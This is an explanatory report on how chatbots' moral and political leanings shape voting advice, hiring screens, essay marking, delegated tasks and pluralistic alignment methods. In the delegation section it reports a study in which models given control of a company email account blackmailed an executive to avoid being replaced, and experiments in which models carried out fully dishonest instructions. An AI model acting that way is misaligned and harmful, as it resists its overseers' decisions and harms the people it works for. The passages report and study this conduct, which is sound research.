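The most troubling evidence concerns the most direct kind of influence, which is recommending a party to a voter who asks. Shortly before the Dutch election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority gave four chatbots profiles of invented voters, each designed to fit a particular party. The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first in 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. If the profiles had been spread evenly over ten parties, two of them should have come first about 20% of the time. Centre parties seldom came first, even for voters whose views matched theirs. The authority advised people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

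In Denmark, by contrast, a team led by Stephanie Brandl used questions from a voting guide to the 2022 election and found that all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties in the centre or to the left of it. Brandl considers them unsuitable for voting advice, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). Before Brazil's 2026 elections, the campaign group Ekō found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok recommended candidates and gave false or misleading information, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026).

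The Dutch and Swedish results measure different things, which may explain why chatbots send voters to the edges in one and sit in the middle in the other. The Swedish distances average a model's texts over 97 proposals, which pulls the results towards the centre, while a recommendation has to name one party. Chatbots may then fall back on the parties that stand most clearly for left and right in their training text, though the Dutch authority's test could not establish this. A conventional voting guide avoids the problem by calculating the match from positions that the parties have confirmed or published, and a chatbot could do the same by passing the user's answers to such a guide.

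## Advice, assessment and delegated work in business and education

People can check a voting guide's advice against the parties' published positions. They have no similar reference for a chatbot's opinion of a business plan or its suggestions for improving an essay, so the model's own priorities can influence the answer more. How much those priorities matter depends on the model's task. A user can ignore the model's advice, but if the model assesses a job application or an exam, its priorities affect someone who may never see the reasons for the assessment. If it acts for a person or a company, its priorities affect what gets done.

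No published study seems to have measured a model's moral profile and then shown that the profile changed a hiring decision, a grade or a company's results. Researchers have tested parts of this connection, but many of their studies varied something other than moral values, such as race, writing style or an instruction to cheat.

### The same business plan in Hindi and Russian

In Anthropic's example, two people ask Claude for feedback on the same business plan, and the one who writes in Hindi may get a warmer reply than the one who writes in Russian. Suppose the plan assumes that every customer will renew each year. In a warm reply, Claude might praise the idea and mention renewals as something to watch, while in a rigorous one it might first ask for evidence that customers renew. Both replies contain the warning, but a founder who reads the warm one may be more willing to borrow money.

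The case is hypothetical. Anthropic measured the values in Claude's replies but not their effect on users, and it suggests next asking users about their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions. Its averages cover all kinds of subjective requests, so the gap for business plans could be larger, smaller or absent. The case also assumes that the founders would take the tone as a verdict and act on it. Huang, Lu and Cai tested short moral stories, not business plans, and found that moral verdicts varied less between languages than between models. The assessment behind the tone may therefore be much the same in both languages.

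A bank that offers such feedback to small businesses could find out fairly cheaply by translating 50 plans and asking the model in each language for written comments and a score out of ten. If only the comments differ, an instruction to begin with the most serious weakness might be enough. If the scores differ too, customers are getting different assessments, and the bank would need to know which are more accurate. The stricter assessments are not automatically better, since a harsh review can put off someone with a good plan.

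### Whether moral advice changes users' judgments

Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl ran the best-known early experiment, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). They asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it argued sometimes for and sometimes against. They then showed one of these answers to each of 767 Americans and asked them to judge a trolley dilemma. The participants' judgments tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without it.

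The same three researchers later tested whether advice needs an argument to influence people. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), some participants read advice with an argument and others read only the recommendation. Both kinds moved people's judgments, and the argument added little. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a moral advisor instead of ChatGPT, so people's readiness to follow advice is not peculiar to chatbots. If arguments make so little difference, a company cannot protect users from a chatbot's values simply by having it give reasons, though reasons do give a careful user something to check.

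Both experiments used a trolley problem and measured the effect immediately. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed 53 participants for two weeks. They rated a set of moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with a control chatbot. Ratings moved in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, by 0.74 to 1.58 standard deviations. Two weeks later the shifts had grown to between 1.04 and 2.07. The control conversations had no effect. Participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them, and they found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing. Their views on punishment stayed the same, so someone might come to see an act as worse without wanting a harsher penalty for it.

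Effects this large from only 53 people need to be replicated, particularly because the effects of persuasion usually fade over two weeks and these grew. Each participant also served as their own comparison, which can make standardized effects look larger than in experiments that compare separate groups. The chatbot was also instructed to persuade, which a workplace assistant normally is not. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who regularly consult a model with low loyalty scores become more lenient about disloyalty. An experiment could give two groups of employees models with different profiles and no special instructions, then have everyone rate the same new scenes a month later.

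How a company builds its chatbot can also change the advice it gives. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) altered moral dilemmas in several ways and checked whether four models reversed their verdicts. Superficial changes had comparatively little effect. Telling the story from another person's point of view had a much larger effect, and changing the procedure, for example by asking for a verdict before the explanation, had the largest.

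Point of view is a problem for a company whose staff all use one assistant. An employee might write that she covered for a colleague who had missed a deadline, while her manager might write that a subordinate hid a problem from him. If the assistant sympathizes with each of them, both will go into their meeting more certain that they are right. Because test results also depend on procedure, a company can't assume that a moral test of the model run with someone else's prompt applies to its own product.

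### Writing help and pupils' opinions

*Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy* (Gaines, 2026) reports that chatbots now give pupils feedback on their work in some American school districts. Research on how AI can help pupils is still extremely limited. Pupils who receive feedback still decide what to change, whereas a tool that completes sentences puts its own words into their text.

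In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used an assistant based on GPT-3 that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. People with the assistant wrote more in favour of its side and were more likely to hold that view in a survey afterwards. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later found the same kind of shift in experiments with autocomplete, and warnings did not prevent it.

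Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had 118 people from India and the United States write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without suggestions from GPT-4o (*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, 2025). The suggestions saved the Americans more effort, and they moved the Indians' writing towards American style and content. An Indian participant who began to type the name of the film star Shah Rukh Khan might see Shaquille O'Neal or Scarlett Johansson suggested instead. This study is more relevant to schools than the earlier experiments, in which the researchers chose the bias, because nobody had told GPT-4o to favour anything.

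These participants were all adults. Pupils might be easier to influence because they are often writing about a question for the first time, or harder because they will discuss it with a teacher and classmates. The studies also do not link the shifts to a moral profile. GPT-4o's suggestions reflected the foods and celebrities it predicted, and may be unrelated to its rating of disloyalty. A school that wants to limit the risk could have pupils write down their position before they open the assistant, which would also let the teacher see whether it changed.

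### Screening job applicants

A model that screens applicants could apply its values to what they write in a résumé or a written interview. Suppose two candidates each found an error in their team's accounts. One reported it to the regulator, and the other persuaded the team to correct it quietly. A model that gives loyalty little weight might prefer the candidate who reported the error, while an employer who cares about discretion might prefer the other. Their preferences could also differ when an applicant mentions church work, union activity or military service.

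Very few experiments have varied details of this kind. The most direct one, by Akshaj Veldanda and colleagues (2023), tested models that are no longer in wide use. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, Bard, Claude and Llama matched résumés that differed in the applicant's race, gender, pregnancy, maternity leave or political affiliation. They found little sign of bias by race or gender, but the models differed in how they handled pregnancy and political affiliation.

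The closest recent study, *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), varied candidates' trust in AI, an attitude that is neither moral nor party-political, while keeping their qualifications matched. Most models marked down the sceptics. The study also showed that this kind of screening can change who sits on a decision-making body and, as a result, how readily that body hands decisions to AI. Of several prompts tested to reduce the bias, the best encouraged the model to base each score on evidence relevant to the job. It reduced the bias considerably but overcorrected in some settings. Whether models also penalise candidates for irrelevant opinions on religion or abortion remains to be tested.

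A method for testing this already exists. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) adapts an approach that labour economists use to study human recruiters. The researchers put a model in the role of a recruiter on a European marketplace for freelancers and work out how much weight it gives to factors such as skill, price and working arrangements. In its simplest form, the method fits an equation to the model's ratings of many profiles in which each factor varies independently:

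$$\text{rating} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{experience} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{price} + \beta_3 \cdot \text{stance}$$

Each $\beta$ after the first is the change in the rating when that factor rises by one unit and the others stay the same. As an invented example, suppose a year of experience adds 0.8 points and mentioning voluntary work for a political party subtracts 0.4. The mention would then cancel out half a year of experience. If researchers repeated this for 20 models and also gave each model the vignettes, they could check whether models that judge disloyalty leniently also give less credit to signs of loyalty in applicants, which would provide the missing evidence on how moral profiles relate to hiring outcomes.

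An employer would have to repeat any such test whenever the model changed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared pairs of résumés that were identical except for a name suggesting the applicant's race, and found that the direction of the racial bias reversed between generations of models. An employer who corrected for the bias found in last year's model could therefore worsen the bias in this year's.

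Models may also favour applicants who use the same software as the employer. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026) reports that, in an experiment with more than 2,200 résumés, several leading models preferred résumés that resembled their own output, a tendency called "self-preference bias". This bias could hide a preference based on values or be mistaken for one, because an applicant whose résumé uses phrases common in a model's output may appear to share the values the model expresses. Experiments on stance should therefore have people and several different models write the test résumés.

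Bias in AI screening can still affect hiring when a person makes the final choice. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 528 people picked job candidates with and without simulated AI recommendations. They chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones, but when the recommendations favoured one race, they did too. Many people know they should ignore race, but they may be less alert to a bias against, say, candidates who stress obedience.

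### Marking essays

A similar risk arises when models grade work, and it varies by subject. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a Llama and a Qwen model on marking answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing. The researchers rewrote some answers in informal language or with the phrasing of a non-native speaker. Essays consistently lost marks, but the changes made almost no difference in mathematics, because "u gotta take away 5" is as correct as "subtract 5 from both sides".

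The two models were poor graders. Their marks correlated only weakly with human marks (0.32 and 0.34), and in mathematics the correlation was about zero because they gave nearly every answer close to full marks. Better models might penalise style less, but the difference between subjects is likely to persist in some form, because an essay has no answer key and the grader has to decide what counts as a good argument. Moral values could also influence that decision.

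No one seems to have given a model equally good essays on opposite sides of a moral question and compared the marks. The paired prompts that Anthropic uses to test political even-handedness would suit such an experiment. A tester could commission pairs of essays on whether a pupil should report a friend who cheated, one putting fairness first and the other loyalty, and keep the pairs that human markers of differing views rate as equally good. If the leniency towards disloyalty that Kirgis measured carries over to marking, the model should give the loyalty essay lower marks than people do. It may well not carry over, since a grader can recognise a good argument while disagreeing with it.

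### When many institutions use one model

A human recruiter's prejudices affect the people who apply to that recruiter, but if hundreds of employers use the same model, its mistakes may affect the same people everywhere they apply. Computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture.

If five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants and make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject a given qualified person who applies to each of them is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If the employers share one model and one set of instructions, the chance is 20%.

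| Arrangement | Chance of rejection by all five | Qualified people with no offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five independent screens | 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 | about 3 |
| Three employers share a model, two have their own | 0.2³ = 0.008 | 80 |
| All five share a model | 0.2 | 2,000 |

Each employer's error rate is the same in every row, so an audit of any one employer would miss the difference.

Monoculture can also harm the employers. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that firms can end up with worse hires by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own recruiters. In an invented example, two firms take turns to hire one person each from three candidates: Ana and Ben, who are equally good, and Carl, who is poor. A screening model ranks Carl first in 10% of cases, second in 30% and last in 60%. If both firms use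 the same ranking, they hire its top two candidates, so one of them hires Carl 40% of the time.

Now suppose each firm has its own recruiter, who is slightly worse than the model and ranks Carl first in 12% of cases, second in 30% and last in 58%. The first firm hires Carl 12% of the time. In the other 88% of cases, Carl and one good candidate remain, and the second recruiter prefers Carl 27% of the time (the 12% in which he comes first, plus half of the 30% in which he comes second). The total chance that Carl is hired is 12% + 0.88 × 27%, or about 36%. The recruiters do better together than the model because the second one judges the candidates independently, whereas with a shared ranking both firms rely on the same mistake.

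In practice, employers' hiring screens would overlap only partly, because employers write different instructions, look for different skills and receive different applicants. Models' judgments are also unstable, so an applicant whose average rating is near the cut-off might pass at one firm and fail at the next by chance. But one the model consistently rates well below the cut-off would rarely pass anywhere. Employers that buy from different vendors may still reject many of the same applicants if the vendors' products run on the same underlying model.

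Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes the first large-scale study of hiring algorithms in actual use. "Systemic rejection" refers to the concern that the same people are rejected everywhere. The data covered 4 million applications to 156 employers in 11 sectors, according to The American Bazaar's *Stanford study reveals bias toward Black and Asian applicants in AI hiring* (2026). The researchers wrote that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to positions where the system discriminated against their racial group. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, gives the figure for Black job seekers as a share of applications, which is a different measure because one person can apply many times.

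Neither version means that a quarter of Black applicants lost a job because of bias, since many would have had the same outcome under a fair system. The study also measured race rather than values, but it shows that researchers can look for shared rejection in real records. This would be harder for moral or political views, because employers do not normally record them.

A pupil whose style irritates one teacher usually gets a different teacher the next year. If one model marks every essay a pupil writes from age 11 to 18, it could mark the pupil down for that style every time, and neither the pupil nor the school would have another marker's opinion to compare with the model's marks.

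### Work that people hand over to a model

When a person delegates a task to a model, the model may refuse an instruction that conflicts with its values, or it may use those values to settle details the instruction left open. In a trial called Project Deal, Anthropic had Claude buy, sell and negotiate for employees in its San Francisco office. An agent selling someone's bicycle in such a market has to decide whether to mention a bent wheel if the buyer doesn't ask. Mentioning it may cost the owner money, and the owner may never have considered the question.

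The most thorough experiments on delegation and honesty are in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). In the main task, participants earned more by reporting higher die rolls, and they could report the rolls themselves or have a machine do it. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they could set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the work, reports that requests for cheating also rose when people could choose the machine's training data. The effects held whether people chose to delegate or had to.

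These results concern the people who gave the orders. They could profit from cheating by setting a vague goal, without telling anyone to cheat. The machines in that part of the research had no values of their own that could conflict with the goal.

In another part of the study, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either human agents or language models. Participants did not always ask the models to cheat more than they asked people to, but Köbis and colleagues report that the models were far more likely than the human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions that named the task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. A general line about ethics in a company's system prompt would probably reduce it less.

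The experiments did not measure the models' moral foundations, so they do not show that honest behaviour goes with any particular profile. They also tested models that companies have since replaced. Philosophy Bench, a newer test that uses simulated office tools, found large differences in models' willingness to deceive. Claude models were the most reluctant. A manager choosing a model for debt collection or insurance claims could learn more from a test like that than from a questionnaire.

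In an earlier test, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave models a goal and control of an email account at a fictional company. Some models from every developer tested resorted to harmful acts, such as blackmailing an executive, when this was the way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal. Direct instructions not to do so reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. The scenarios left the models few other options, so the rates of harmful behaviour are a poor guide to ordinary office work. Anthropic has since published research on how it reduced the behaviour in Claude.

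Tests in which a model's choices have consequences were rare until recently. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models from 2020 to mid-2025. It found that 66 used fixed test cases and only two used interactive scenarios. Only one made the model find the morally relevant details in a raw stream of information. Agents at work have to do this constantly, because an email that raises a question of fairness isn't labelled as doing so. The survey also notes that a model's understanding of moral concepts does not predict whether it will act on them. This is a good reason to doubt that scores on vignettes, which already point to the moral issue, predict how an agent will behave.

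In schools, the most common delegated task is probably homework. A pupil who asks for "an essay that will get an A" gives a model the same kind of vague goal that Köbis's participants did, and one model may write the essay while another offers to help with an outline. A school might choose a model because it tends to withhold finished homework, as some Claude models did in Zhang's tests, and a software company might avoid it for the same reason.

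### Grok in El Salvador's public schools

On 11 December 2025, El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, announced an agreement with xAI to bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools (Associated Press' *El Salvador teams up with Elon Musk's xAI to bring AI* (2025)). The plan was to offer over a million pupils tutoring that adjusts to each child's pace. Digital Watch's *El Salvador partners with xAI on nationwide AI education plan* reports that the two-year agreement also covers tools to help teachers plan lessons and mark work. The same company's model could therefore end up both advising pupils and assessing them. Singer (2026) describes similar agreements signed by other governments, including one with Microsoft for more than 200,000 students and educators in the United Arab Emirates and one that will give 165,000 educators in Kazakhstan a version of ChatGPT.

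Less than a year later, the Salvadoran programme is large but well short of the original figures. In October 2026, Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) reported that it covered 1,000 schools and aimed to reach about 500,000 pupils. Bukele has promised to extend it to every public school within 18 months. The programme is part of a wider reform that began in ten schools in 2024, before the agreement with xAI. In March, the World Bank (2026) approved a programme to help modernize teaching in grades 2 to 11.

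Grok's share of the teaching is unclear. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) names Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs as toolmakers alongside Grok. According to Minero's *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (2026), the tutor sets exercises, answers questions, repeats explanations and adapts to the pupil's level.

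In September 2026, Bukele announced that pupils in 171 pilot schools had scored about the same as the German and Swedish averages in reading, mathematics and science. The scores come from 1,198 pupils, an average of seven per school, who took a version of the international PISA test in June. They do not show how much the AI tutors contributed. *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* (Carranza, 2026) reports that Bukele himself said the schools were not a representative sample and the gains were not due to the tutors alone. The government had chosen schools with adequate buildings, internet connections and willing communities, and the pilot also included teacher training. The pilot had run for a little over a year, so it must have started before xAI signed its agreement.

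Nobody seems to have published a test of the tutor's values. Most arithmetic exercises have little to do with values, but pupils can also ask about history, family life or the government. The reforms include new rules on discipline and courtesy and a ban on inclusive language in state schools (The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025)), but it isn't known whether the tutor's instructions reflect them. Grok differed from other models on gender in both the Swedish and the American political tests. Those tests used the standard model, and a school version with its own system prompt could answer differently.

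xAI and the government said at the outset that they would jointly develop frameworks for governance, auditing and safety, according to BABL AI's *xAI and El Salvador Launch National AI Tutoring Initiative for Public Schools*. An auditor with access to the classroom version could put the same few hundred questions to it and to ordinary Grok, in Spanish, and compare the answers. Salvadoran parents and teachers could then say which differences they want.

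## Ways to make one model serve people with different values

If an auditor showed Salvadoran parents how the classroom tutor's answers differ from ordinary Grok's, the parents would probably disagree with each other about which answers they preferred. Any company whose customers have conflicting values faces the same problem. It could try to make its model match the average of human views, stay neutral, present the range of reasonable views, or follow each user's values. On a question such as assisted dying, each aim would lead to a different reply.

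### Is the human average the right target?

Kirgis measured how far models' ratings are from the average American's. This baseline makes models comparable, but the distance is not necessarily an error that developers should correct, because the average opinion can be wrong. Suppose 30% of a population thinks that women should not hold public office. A model that matched the population exactly would say so in about 30% of its answers to that question. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues acknowledge in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) that matching a population can reproduce harmful opinions, and suggest excluding unreasonable answers first. That would remove the worst cases, but the model would no longer match the population, and somebody would have to decide what counts as reasonable.

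An average also conceals how badly an answer serves the minority. Sorensen's team gives a formula, taken from earlier work, for combining people's satisfaction with an answer into one score:

$$W(\alpha) = \left[\frac{s_1^{1-\alpha} + s_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + s_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $s_1$ is the satisfaction of the first person, $s_2$ that of the second and so on, $n$ is the number of people, and $\alpha$ sets how much extra weight dissatisfied people get. At $\alpha = 0$ the score is the ordinary average. At $\alpha = 1$ a separate formula applies, the geometric mean, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit the score approaches that of the least satisfied person. In this invented example, ten people judge two answers:

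| Answer | Six people | Four people | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha \to \infty$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the majority's side | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Compromise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The majority's answer does best on the ordinary average but not on the other two scores. Survey data cannot determine which score is right. Preference training tends to favor the ordinary average, because it usually fits the average preference and treats disagreement between raters as noise. All three scores also require a common scale for everyone's satisfaction, and value pluralists such as Berlin deny that basic values have one.

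### Neutrality as a matter of degree

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no model can be fully neutral. A position between left and right is still a political position, and saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. The ideal of neutrality depends on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. Neutrality is also technically difficult, because training text and human ratings carry people's leanings into the model, and a model that is neutral on average can still give one user a one-sided answer.

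These arguments show that a model cannot be neutral in every sense at once, but it may still be neutral in some. A model that declines to discuss a tax cut may help the side that is already winning, but it can still apply the same rule to both sides. Fisher's team accepts that some narrower kinds of neutrality may be possible for people who already agree on values such as tolerance. The team follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and describes eight ways to approximate it.

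| Approximation | What the model or company does | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | Declines to answer | May withhold useful facts |
| Avoidance | Gives related facts without answering | Confuses users, and the facts may hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presents all reasonable views | Long answers and false balance |
| Output transparency | Labels a biased answer as biased | The bias can still influence people |
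| Uniform neutrality | Treats users and topics alike | No personal advice |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirrors the user's own leaning | Reinforces that leaning |
| System transparency | Publishes the model's overall biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many differently biased models compete | Contradictory answers and more misinformation |

Uniform and reflective neutrality are nearly opposites, so a company that promises neutrality without specifying which kind hasn't told its customers how its model will behave. Combining the methods can also hide bias, because each refusal may look neutral even if the model refuses requests from only one side.

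Fisher's team tested which approximations models used in early 2025. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of political opinion questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 68.8% of questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and avoided another 16.7%, although the researchers thought these questions deserved a direct answer. The declaration bans slavery and torture, and few people would want a balanced answer about those. GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and agreed with human checkers 75% of the time. Not every successor to GPT-4o was as balanced, and GPT-5.5 gave one-sided answers to *The Washington Post*.

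### Three forms of pluralism and how to measure them

Sorensen's team also defined the three forms of pluralism precisely enough for researchers to measure them.

A model is Overton-pluralistic if its reply contains all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Suppose researchers list six reasonable views on a question, and a reply presents three of them plus one view that is not on the list. Its coverage is 3/6, or 50%, and its precision (the share of its views that are on the list) is 3/4, or 75%. Researchers need both figures because a model can raise its coverage simply by writing more.

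Steerable pluralism means that a model told to answer from a certain perspective does so faithfully. With survey questions, researchers usually check how often the model picks the answer most common in the group it speaks for. But a model can give the correct answer while applying the wrong values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models applying an organisation's decision policy. In one domain, the models had similar accuracy even though some followed the intended reasoning much more closely than others. A bank that checks only which loans a model approves could therefore miss that the model is weighing the wrong factors.

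Distributional pluralism means that a model is as likely to give each answer as the people in a specified population are. One simple measure of the gap is the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, M) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} \left| P(y) - M(y) \right|$$

$P(y)$ is the share of people who give answer $y$, and $M(y)$ is the share of the model's runs that do. If a population splits 60 to 40 and the model answers 95 to 5, the distance is ½ × (|0.60 − 0.95| + |0.40 − 0.05|) = 0.35, which means 35% of the model's answers would have to change to match the population. A model that always gave the majority answer would score only slightly higher, at 0.40. Many papers use the Jensen–Shannon distance instead, which is about 0.37 for this example (with base-2 logarithms). When Sorensen's team compared models with Americans' survey answers, post-training raised that distance from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's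 Gemma and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

A model can match a population's overall answers perfectly and still be very wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a population of two equal groups, one in which 80% of people choose option A and one in which 20% do. A model that reverses the two groups still matches the population's 50–50 split, so its overall distance is zero, but its distance from each group is 0.6. A developer that claims its model matches a country should therefore also report the model's distance from groups within that country.

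Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but works poorly for advice, because each user sees only one answer. In the 60–40 case, four users in ten would get the minority view with no sign that most people disagree. Overton pluralism suits contested public questions better, and steerable pluralism suits personal decisions in which the user's priorities should count.

### Combining several viewpoints

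An early system, *Modular Pluralism* (2024), attempted all three forms by giving a large model comments generated by small ones. Its developers trained six copies of Mistral 7B on news and social media from the left, centre and right. For an Overton answer, each of these "community models" generates a comment on the question, and the large model summarises the comments. For a steered answer, the large model picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective and builds on it. For a distributional answer, the large model calculates its answer probabilities separately with each comment as input, and the system averages them using weights such as each party's share of registered voters.

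The method increased coverage of a reference list of values by 68.5% on average. When ChatGPT answered survey questions on behalf of different American groups, its accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.4%. Instructing ChatGPT to reflect diverse values, without the community models, lowered its accuracy to 48.9%. Adding a community requires only one more small model, but someone has to collect suitable text from that community. The choice of communities also matters. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reported in *VISPA* that, in later tests on health questions, six of seven large models covered fewer values with the six community models than without them, perhaps because the community models had learned from political material.

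VISPA gets its different viewpoints from inside a single open model. A separate model scores 31 values from several traditions, including achievement, deontology, Ubuntu and karma, for relevance to the question and keeps the top six. The open model then writes one comment per value while VISPA steers its activations towards that value, much as Yu's team did with the moral foundations. VISPA adjusts the steering strength for each question. It steers towards one value at a time because combining several directions makes the text unstable and weakens each value's influence. A main model then combines the comments, as in Modular Pluralism.

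Zheng's team compared the two systems with Ethos, which prompts one model to play several roles. These results are for general questions, with Llama 2 as the main model:

| Measure | Modular Pluralism | Ethos | VISPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overton: values covered | 22.2% | 30.0% | 30.3% |
| Steerable: accuracy | 34.5% | 37.7% | 37.3% |
| Distributional: distance (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

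VISPA performs about as well as role-playing on the first two measures and clearly better on the third. But even the best systems missed about 70% of the values on the reference list. The main model can be a closed one such as ChatGPT, but the steering requires access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't apply it directly to GPT or Claude.

Both systems have to generate several texts for every question. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to present several views on their own. They rewarded each reply for coverage, the share of reference views it matched, and for uniqueness, the share of its own views that were distinct. For example, a reply that lists five views, two of them near-duplicates of each other, and matches four of eight reference views gets 4/8 = 0.5 for coverage and 4/5 = 0.8 for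 uniqueness. Training raised the average coverage score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 46.7%, compared with 27.2% for the untrained version when told to give several perspectives. The trained model beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS by 37.4% and a modular system by 19.1%.

However, a model wrote the reference views and people only reviewed them. Neither reward penalises a distinct view that hardly anyone holds, so training may encourage long lists. Someone deciding whether to move a parent into a care home might be better off with two considerations relevant to their situation than with ten perspectives and no help choosing between them.

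### Training on the spread of answers

Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers usually gives a model one correct answer per question. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small Llama model on the percentages of Americans who chose each answer to survey questions. The training minimises the cross-entropy:

$$L = -\sum_{y} P(y)\,\ln M(y)$$

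If people split 60 to 40 on a question, a model that answers 95 to 5 in favor of the majority has a cross-entropy loss of −(0.6 ln 0.95 + 0.4 ln 0.05) = 1.23. The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the model reproduces the 60 to 40 split.

Jo measured the gap between the model's answers and people's answers using the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far apart the answer options are. After training, the average distance was 0.13 on questions the model had not seen, compared with 0.22 for the original model over the whole dataset. Making the original model less confident by the same amount on every question reduced the distance to 0.17, so roughly half the improvement required no new knowledge of public opinion.

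The effect did not carry over to conversation, where the trained model's free-form replies, including those about the death penalty and universal healthcare, were not discernibly different from the original's. The trained model also did worse on most of the general-knowledge topics that Jo shows. A second copy, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, got better at general knowledge but cut off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without the punchline. These losses may be smaller in larger models, but developers should test unrelated abilities after this kind of training.

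### Following one person's values

A user may want an assistant that gives some weight to tradition without treating it as decisive. VALUEFLOW, the system by Kim and colleagues, lets the user specify both a value and its strength. The team first had to find a reliable way to measure strength. When several models rated how strongly a text supported or opposed a value, they disagreed about the direction in 48% of cases. Asking them which of two texts expressed the value more strongly, and calculating scores from many such comparisons, reduced this to 29%. If the scores of two texts are $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the chance that the first ranks higher is

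$$\frac{e^{\theta_1}}{e^{\theta_1}+e^{\theta_2}}$$

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance (before the team rescales the scores to run from −10 to 10).

In tests of ten models, requesting a value at a chosen strength gave only rough control over how strongly the models expressed it. The expressed strength did not follow the requested strength evenly in both directions, and when the team requested several values at once, a strong one tended to dominate. Profiles still helped models predict people's survey answers. For example, the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 in predicting answers for people of different religions rose from 44.5% to 57.4%.

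Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tried to match a model's responses to each user's values. They used profiles of 152 Americans, based on a 57-item questionnaire about 19 values, and 1,501 scenarios in which values conflict. For each request, the system multiplies the user's score for each value by that value's relevance to the request (0, 0.5 or 1) and keeps the two values with the highest products. For example, a user who asks whether to leave a steady job to start a business might score 1.0 for achievement, 0.4 for security and 1.2 for caring. If the relevance scores are 1, 1 and 0, the system picks achievement and security. It ignores caring, her highest-scoring value, because the question doesn't involve it.

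| What the model received | Match with the user's ranking of values | Logical quality (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, ethnicity and politics | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| The two relevant values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| The two relevant values, plus training for each | 0.522 | 3.41 |

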